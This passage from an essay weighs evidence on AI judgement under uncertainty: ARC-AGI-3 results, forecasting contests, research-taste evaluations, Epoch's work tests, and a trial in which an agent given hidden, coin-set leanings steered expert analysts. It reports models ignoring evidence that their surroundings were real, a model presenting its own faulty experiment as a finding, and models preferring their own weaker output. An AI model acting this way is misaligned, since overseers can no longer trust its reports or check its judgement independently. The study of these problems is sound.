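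A test that counts actions penalises systems that try everything. In a trial competition in 2025, the winning program learned which actions changed the picture and then searched as many combinations as it could. It scored 12.58 per cent on a small set of hidden games. When the full test appeared in March 2026, the best of the leading language models scored 0.5 per cent.

### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent

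Within nine months, models had reached the top of the scale. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results* with the December results from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). *Results* appears to list each model under its best setup.

| Model | Standard setup | Best setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google, October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
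| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, November) | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup for OpenAI's models also keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup, but an earlier OpenAI model solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

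The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, since the human players did not forget their thoughts after every move. Keeping the reasoning also does not give a model any information about the game.

Before the launch, the Foundation hired researchers to build software around three of the public games. With one such program, the model Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The Foundation concluded that a strategy people have worked out for some games may not work on games they have not seen. When such software does raise a model's score, part of the judgement comes from the people who wrote it. The same caution applies to Zeng and colleagues' self-reported result of about 99 per cent, which covers only the public games.

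### How the models find the rules

According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra in the adapted setup used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize found that once a leading model had understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even in games they solved.

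The model's notes and tools give some idea of how it reached that understanding. One game is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols, although the player at first sees only coloured cells. In a separate run in which it could write and run code, GPT-6 Astra began with a program for finding its way around, then added rules for combat and later a model of how the patrols moved. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The model thus extended its description of the game as it discovered more. The human players had no such tools, so this run cannot show that the model reasons better than they do.

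*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a smaller system with a similar method. The system ran a freely available model without internet access and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition. Its agents tested guesses about the rules with short series of moves, and kept files of the rules they had confirmed and the guesses they had ruled out. A person designed the method of guessing and testing, but the agents still had to find the right guesses for each game.

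These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that an algorithm can work only with objects and properties that somebody defined for it beforehand. Nobody told GPT-6 Astra that its maze contained patrols, but it distinguished them from the other coloured cells because doing so helped it predict what would happen. Smith's account led us to look for a system that sorts unlabelled cases into useful groups and revises its categories when they fail, and this system did both on a small scale.

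Roli and colleagues could answer that guards, patrols and mazes are old ideas that appeared many times in the model's training data. That is true, and the designers limited the games to ideas that nearly everybody has. The model showed reflecting judgement in Kant's sense, because it started from particular cases and found concepts to fit them, but it did not have to invent a concept. Faisal reports that the Foundation is now developing ARC-AGI-4 to test whether systems can create new ideas instead of applying known ones.

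Practice is another possible explanation. The Foundation suspects that puzzles from the earlier ARC tests were common in the training data of leading models. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colours although nobody had given it the code. If developers have since trained models on thousands of games like those in ARC-AGI-3, a new game is less novel to the models and closer to belonging to one of Knight's classes of similar cases. Keeping most of the games private prevents models from memorising them but not from practising on similar ones. However, the human players had presumably played other games too, and we do not usually say that experience disqualifies a person from showing judgement.

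### What the designers still fix

Each of these games is a small world for its designer, whose short program determines everything that can happen. A first-time player faces unawareness, because the rules and the way to win are not on any list it has. The player also faces an open description, because it has to decide what the coloured cells represent. Both problems are much milder for the player than for the founder.

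An AI player knows that there is a game and that it can be won. If a hundred moves achieve nothing, it can infer that its idea of the game is wrong and look for another. A founder who gets no orders, however, cannot tell whether she is close to success or there is no market at all, so she does not know whether to change her approach or give up.

The player also gets a clear signal when it completes a level, and in many games it can undo a mistake. It does not have to decide whether winning is worth the effort. Moves have fixed effects, and no rival changes the game while the player is thinking. ARC Prize acknowledges these limits, describing the games as having "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals", and does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

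A perfect score therefore shows that AI systems can act sensibly without being told the rules and the goal. It does not show how they would do if there might be no goal worth pursuing, or if a mistake could not be undone.

### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests come closer to the founder's situation in one respect, because they concern real events that nobody designed. The website Metaculus holds a Cup each season that anyone can enter, including the makers of AI systems. Its roughly fifty questions include who will win the elections in Nepal and whether the United States will attack Iran, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Entrants answer with probabilities, and Metaculus scores them once the outcome is known.

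In the spring 2026 forecasting Cup, people took the first two places and an AI system came third. By 20 August, an AI system was leading the summer Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, but he has since changed his mind.

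With so few questions, luck has a large effect on who wins. A separate Metaculus comparison reduces it somewhat by pitting a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots, which are AI programs that forecast without human help. On a yes-or-no question, the difference between the teams is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for what happened)

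where ln is the natural logarithm. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots were behind by an average of 20 points per question. That is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome a 50 per cent chance and giving it 61 per cent. The gap fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 points that summer, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A gap of 0.26 is like the difference between 50 per cent and 50.13 per cent, and is far too small to show that either team is better.

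In that comparison, four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored about 12 points below the professionals. Most forecasting programs are therefore clearly worse than a good professional team, while the best are about equal to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* drew a similar conclusion in July from a different set of questions. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good records in forecasting contests.

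*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by people, is more sceptical. Good Judgment objects that the Metaculus questions are all short-term, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. The paper also describes superforecasters who barely changed their forecasts after striking news because the American central bank had given no signal of its own. They turned out to be right, whereas a program that follows market prices would have moved with the market. This is a good reason not to build a forecaster that follows prices, but an AI system does not have to do so. The objection about short-term questions is stronger, but it gives no reason to think that people would do better at long range, where the specialists in Tetlock's study did badly.

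### Why a good forecast does not reveal a missing possibility

Forecasting questions mostly involve ambiguity about probabilities. For example, elections in Nepal are too few and too different to give a reliable frequency. But each question states the possible answers, the deadline and how the right answer will be determined.

The founder could get the number missing from her table by asking a forecasting system how likely it is that at least fifty hospitals will buy her device by the end of next year. Knight thought that a manufacturer's record in other decisions gives some basis for trusting his estimates, and a bot can build up a much longer record than any manufacturer. In the spring round of the contests, according to Metaculus, the bots faced 297 scored questions. If a system did well on them, its estimate for the hospitals deserves more trust than an untested guess, as long as her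 question is reasonably like those in the contest.

A person can ask a forecasting question about hospitals only if she has already thought of hospitals. Unawareness makes it difficult to think of what to ask about, and whoever writes the question has already done that part.

Unforeseen events affect forecasting results. A forecaster may be almost sure that an election will take place on time but give it 95 per cent instead of 99, because something she has not thought of could delay it. If elections are delayed about one time in twenty, this allowance will improve her score. She can make it without knowing what might cause a delay, since every cause leads to the same listed answer. A founder, however, needs to know what the unlisted event is, because a new law and a free rival product call for different responses.

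A contest could test unawareness more directly by asking entrants in January to name the developments that would matter most to an industry by December. Scoring it would be harder, because judges would have to decide which developments had mattered and whether a vague entry had anticipated them.

### Acting on a wrong description

Unlike a player in ARC-AGI-3, who gets no description of the game, the founder starts with a plausible description of her business and has to notice that it is wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models were on the real internet although their instructions described a simulation. It found that the models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that their surroundings were real. Separate copies of one of the models were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw pieces of the same evidence without the earlier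 work.

The four incidents show that a system can fail to question a description even when it can read the evidence against it, though they are too few to show how often this happens. Smith would keep his belief that cups do not leap because a great deal of experience supports it. The models got their belief that they were in a simulation from a sentence in their instructions, so they should have abandoned it much sooner.

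The comparison with the separate copies also suggests that an agent with no savings at risk may still explain away bad news because of the task it is pursuing, so it may not see the founder's position more clearly than she does. She could guard against this by giving a second copy the order book, without telling it that she sells kitchen equipment, and asking what kind of business it thinks this is.

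Changing how the rook moves partway through a chess game would test this ability more systematically. A system that had learned the old rule thoroughly would have good reason to rely on it, and would have to detect that the rule no longer worked before it could start looking for the new one.

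## How AI systems judge where no answer key exists

A program learning how the rook now moves gets feedback on every move it tries, but the founder gets no such feedback when she decides that her product is storage for medicines rather than a kitchen device. If an AI agent made that decision for her, researchers could not score it against a correct answer, as they can with a game or an election forecast. They would have to use substitutes, all of which can reward bad judgement.

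### Scoring without a correct answer

The most common substitute for an answer key is agreement with experts. Researchers could show the founder's order book to ten experienced entrepreneurs and give the agent a mark whenever it chooses as most of them do. The mark means little if the entrepreneurs disagree with one another, and they may be wrong even when they agree. A program that accepted Barry Marshall's correct explanation of ulcers when most doctors found it preposterous would have scored badly.

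Researchers can instead wait and see what happens. This is slow, and luck affects the result. A sensible launch can fail because a supplier's factory burns down. The founder also learns only how her chosen option turned out. Luck matters less over many similar decisions, as in forecasting contests, but under radical uncertainty there are often none to count.

Consistency is quicker to test. Researchers can ask the agent to compare building with licensing, then swap the order of the options and ask again. If the agent changes its choice, something irrelevant has influenced it. But an agent that always prefers the option with the longer description would pass this test, as would Binmore's roulette player, whose bets were consistent but did not fit the wheel.

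Researchers can also test whether a system recognises when the evidence does not settle a question. A system that declines to answer anything would get full marks on such questions, so the test must also include answerable ones. Whoever writes the test must know which questions are answerable, and that can be disputed. Keynes and Ramsey, for example, would have disagreed about whether the founder can assign a probability to adoption.

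### Choosing between research proposals

AI safety research, which tries to prevent harm from AI systems, often has no clear measure of success. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models prefer the same safety research proposals as experienced researchers do.

Baig and colleagues used a model to write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals. Four of them scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. To check a researcher's preferences, the team compared them with those of the other pair, who had not heard that researcher's discussion.

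The researchers initially agreed 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance, and 49 per cent of the time after discussion. Agreement reached 68 per cent only for judgements in which a researcher still reported strong confidence after the discussion. Confidence that survived discussion was therefore somewhat informative here, although Kahneman and Klein had good reasons to distrust confidence. Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals that one such confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that experts agree with the chosen labels for these pairs 77 per cent of the time.

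Recordings of the discussions help explain why experts disagree so much. About 37 per cent of the disagreements came from misreadings, confusing text, uncertainty about how far a proposal answered its question, or ignorance of earlier work. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would work in new settings, and 21 per cent from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. These last two kinds of disagreement are about probabilities and payoffs, which the founder lacks.

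The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues could not distinguish the other models' results from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way for a score of 60 per cent and about nine for the experts' 77 per cent. The true margins are wider because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. The gap between the best model and the experts is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

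Disagreement among the experts also affects how to read the scores. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each expert picks it with probability a, making mistakes independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 77 per cent then means that each expert is right about 87 per cent of the time. A model that picks the better proposal with probability m matches an expert's label with probability

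a · m + (1 − a) · (1 − m)

For this to equal 60 per cent, m must be about 0.64, which would put the model 23 points behind the experts, not 17. But if the experts share a mistake, such as overrating a fashionable technique, they will agree with one another and mark down a model that avoids it. Low agreement with the experts could therefore mean that the model has poor judgement, or that it has different and possibly better judgement. To find out, somebody would have to carry out proposals the model and the experts disagree on and see which taught them more.

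Some of the models' errors would be errors even if the experts were wrong. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, even though they were instructed not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs of proposals that answered the same question. The gain amounts to only about three pairs, but it suggests that the models' habit of answering what someone has asked was making their judgements less accurate.

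### Work that an employer would accept

Choosing between two finished proposals is a small part of most jobs. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, therefore tested models on its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October round, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the output of the two best models met 65 per cent of the criteria Epoch would use to assess an employee. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement.

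One of the failures resembles Smith's example of the leaping coffee cup. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small trial experiment on other models, and it gave them too little room to write their answers, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra reported this as an important finding about what those models could do, when it should have suspected its own set-up.

In November, Epoch tested six models again. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This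 preference may be connected to their reliance on first attempts, since a model that fails to recognise that its draft is worse has no basis for writing another.

The headline result understates what the models can do. Work that meets 82 per cent of the requirements fails, even if an editor could fix the rest in ten minutes. Epoch had also dropped a simple charting task from the October evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that work. Removing the tasks that models can do leaves the ones they fail. In the November round, two Claude models analysed a data centre to the standard expected of a contractor. The failures in judgement are still informative, because an employee who mistook a faulty set-up for a discovery would do harm that an editor might not notice.

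### Results that favour the models

Models do much better when their choices lead to a measurable result. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same separate program wrote the code for every model so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. The human standard for each problem was the best attempt by any expert who tried it, and 24 experts took part in total.

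Sherburn measured how much computing a researcher's experiments needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it could match their result with about 43 per cent of the computing. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the lower end favours the model. Each of the model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead on TasteVal. He suspects that the test measures experimental design more than research taste, and that some of the new score may come from leaked information. The first doubt fits Sherburn's own description, which counts choosing interesting problems as part of research taste, because Sherburn gave every model a fixed problem.

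Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The agents could measure their progress on public tests. The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

GPT-6.2 Astra leads a test of designing experiments but scores below chance on a test of choosing between proposals. This is less surprising if judgement involves two separate abilities, choosing well within a problem that somebody has posed and deciding which problem is worth posing. A founder needs the second ability first, and the measurable tests leave it out.

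### Thinking longer about unsettled questions

In TASTE, Claude Fable 5 matched the experts 48 per cent of the time when it reasoned briefly and 60 per cent when it reasoned as long as possible. In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) predicted the opposite for questions whose probability cannot be determined.

According to Bogdan, more evidence helps only a reasoner who knows roughly how reliable it is. Suppose the founder compares hospitals with kitchens by looking at early orders, then at what her friends think, then at a magazine article. If she has no idea how far to trust the later sources, they may only confuse her. In Bogdan's mathematical model, an agent that is unsure enough about reliability should stop after a limited number of clues. Under a further condition, it makes the same choices as take-the-best, a rule that Gigerenzer studied. The rule is to go through the clues from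 most to least reliable, stop at the first one that favours either option, and choose that option.

The proof depends on what the agent is trying to minimise. In the model, each extra clue commits the agent more firmly to a view of its own reliability, and that commitment carries a penalty. An agent that maximises expected utility faces no such penalty and can give a doubtful clue little weight. The theorem therefore explains why stopping early could be rational, but does not prove that every rational agent should do so.

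To test the prediction, Bogdan wrote 79 questions in four groups: forecasts of one-off events, invented situations, open-ended dilemmas, and situations that depend on what other people will do. In one dilemma, a hospital has a single ventilator and two patients with identical medical prospects, a young single parent and an older doctor. Another 50 items served as controls. Seven models answered 45 of the items under five conditions: no written reasoning, about 3 steps, about 7 steps, about 15 steps, and reasoning of no set length. Five repetitions of each combination gave 7,875 responses.

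Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on the uncertain questions by about 17.3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 7.7 to 25.5. There was no such loss on control questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the more capable of the medium-sized and large models, weaker in the two leading commercial systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models.

Accuracy is an odd measure for answers to the ventilator dilemma, because the result depends on what someone has decided a good answer looks like. If the scoring favours a firm, coherent position, a model whose reasoning leads it to hesitate will lose marks, even where hesitation is reasonable. Accuracy is a more convincing measure for forecasts, which can eventually be checked against whether the event happened.

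The two findings about longer reasoning can both be true. Baig and colleagues removed the pairs on which experts were unsure, so the remaining ones gave a model something to work out, whereas Bogdan looked for questions that leave little to work out by thinking longer. This doesn't help the founder's agent, which would have to know which kind of question it faced before deciding how long to think.

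### Who decided

People and AI systems often make judgements together. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who delegate work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this assumption with 50 professional analysts who specialise in working out causes from data.

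Each analyst spent about an hour with an AI agent evaluating an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommended whether to expand or end it. The analysis required four decisions before the recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists two defensible options for each:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Yield for the money spent | Yield for the land used |
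| Method of comparison | Adjust for differences in the farms' levels | Compare changes over time between groups |
| Farms to cover | All members | Only farms in the programme |
| Weighting | By how much a farm produces | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the programme | Expand it |

Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour for each decision. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, but only after 17 analysts had started.

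The analysts chose the agent's option in 86 per cent of the four analytical decisions. Because a coin set the agent's leaning, an analyst who ignored it would still agree with it about half the time. If nobody deliberately opposed the agent, the 14 per cent of choices that went against it came from analysts with their own view, and about another 14 per cent matched it by chance. The remaining 72 per cent or so would have gone the other way if the coin had. Analysts who had already taken a side were also 53 percentage points more likely to abandon it when the agent leaned the other way.

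The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation, where its leaning made a difference of 17 points, which could be chance. But its leanings on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. The agent hardly had to argue for a conclusion once the analysts had accepted the measure and the method that led to it. Savage thought that selecting the small world was a matter of judgement, but the analysts largely followed the agent's leanings, which had been set by coin toss.

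Both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent made no mistake, and a busy person may sensibly accept a colleague's reasonable suggestion. The trial compared only the agent's two leanings, so we cannot tell from it whether a persuasive human colleague would have had the same effect. The analysts might also have resisted more if the farms had been real and their reputations had depended on the result. The trial does show that a person's approval is weak evidence of a second, independent judgement, so an analyst employed to check an agent may only repeat the agent's opinion.

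The analysts' own accounts would not have revealed this. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may have been sincere, since the arguments could have persuaded them. In that case they acted for the reasons they gave, as Davidson requires, but the coin had determined which reasons they heard.

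The trial cannot show how well the agent judges, because the agent did not choose its side. It argued successfully for whichever option the coin selected, which is evidence of skill in advocacy. To test its judgement, researchers would have to remove the assigned leanings and see whether it noticed that both options were defensible. They could also check whether its choices suited the programme's purpose, for example by varying whether the cooperative was short of land or money.

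### When people stop saying "I don't know"

In experiments with 3,132 people in July 2026, access to AI advice nearly ended their willingness to answer "I don't know". This could be an improvement if the question has an answer and the advice is good, as when someone looks up a fact in an encyclopaedia. It is a loss when nobody knows the answer. Keynes wrote that we simply do not know what the price of copper will be in twenty years, and that would still be true if a program offered a figure.

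The founder has to act either way, but admitting that she does not know can affect the terms she accepts. If she licenses her device while regarding the market as unknown, she will ask for a short contract and keep watching the orders, whereas she may sign for ten years if she has accepted a figure of 60 per cent from her agent. Admitting ignorance also gives people a reason to look for possibilities they have missed, and a fluent answer can remove that reason without adding any evidence.

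An agent could help by declining to give a figure, or by explaining how little evidence supports it. Developers have a reason to discourage this if users prefer confident answers. A test that gives no credit for "I don't know" also encourages guessing, because a guess can only raise the score.

### Limits in principle or gaps in training

Most of these failures look more like gaps in training and testing than limits on what an algorithm can do. Removing the question above two research proposals improved the models' choices, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's work, although the two have similar general ability. A limit in principle should not depend on whether a prompt includes that question, or differ much between two such similar models. Baig and colleagues note that most efforts to automate research have concentrated on fields with clear measures of success,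 such as mathematics and software. Models have probably improved less at work that developers rarely reward.

TASTE provides the best evidence on the other side. Newer models have not done better on it, although they have improved at almost everything else, so this kind of judgement does not simply come with greater general ability. Showing the models examples of the experts' preferences helped only some of them. Models that saw such examples often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked, as someone who believes that machines only reckon would expect.

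Further training could help decide between the two explanations. Developers could train a model on the considered judgements of experts in several fields, then test it with different experts in a field it had not trained on. If it did well, the earlier failures came from a lack of suitable training. If it learned only the tastes of the people who trained it, that method would have failed, but another might still work.

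Researchers can also build tests in which they know the answer but the system must judge what kind of situation it is in. For example, they could give it 100 experiments with surprising results, half caused by a fault they planted and half by something real. A system that always blames the set-up finds all 50 faults but throws away all 50 discoveries, and one that always believes the result does the reverse. To get more than 50 right, a system has to tell a faulty set-up from a mistaken theory. The researchers should include faults that nobody has described before, and should give the same experiments and the same amount of time to people, many of whom would also find the task hard.
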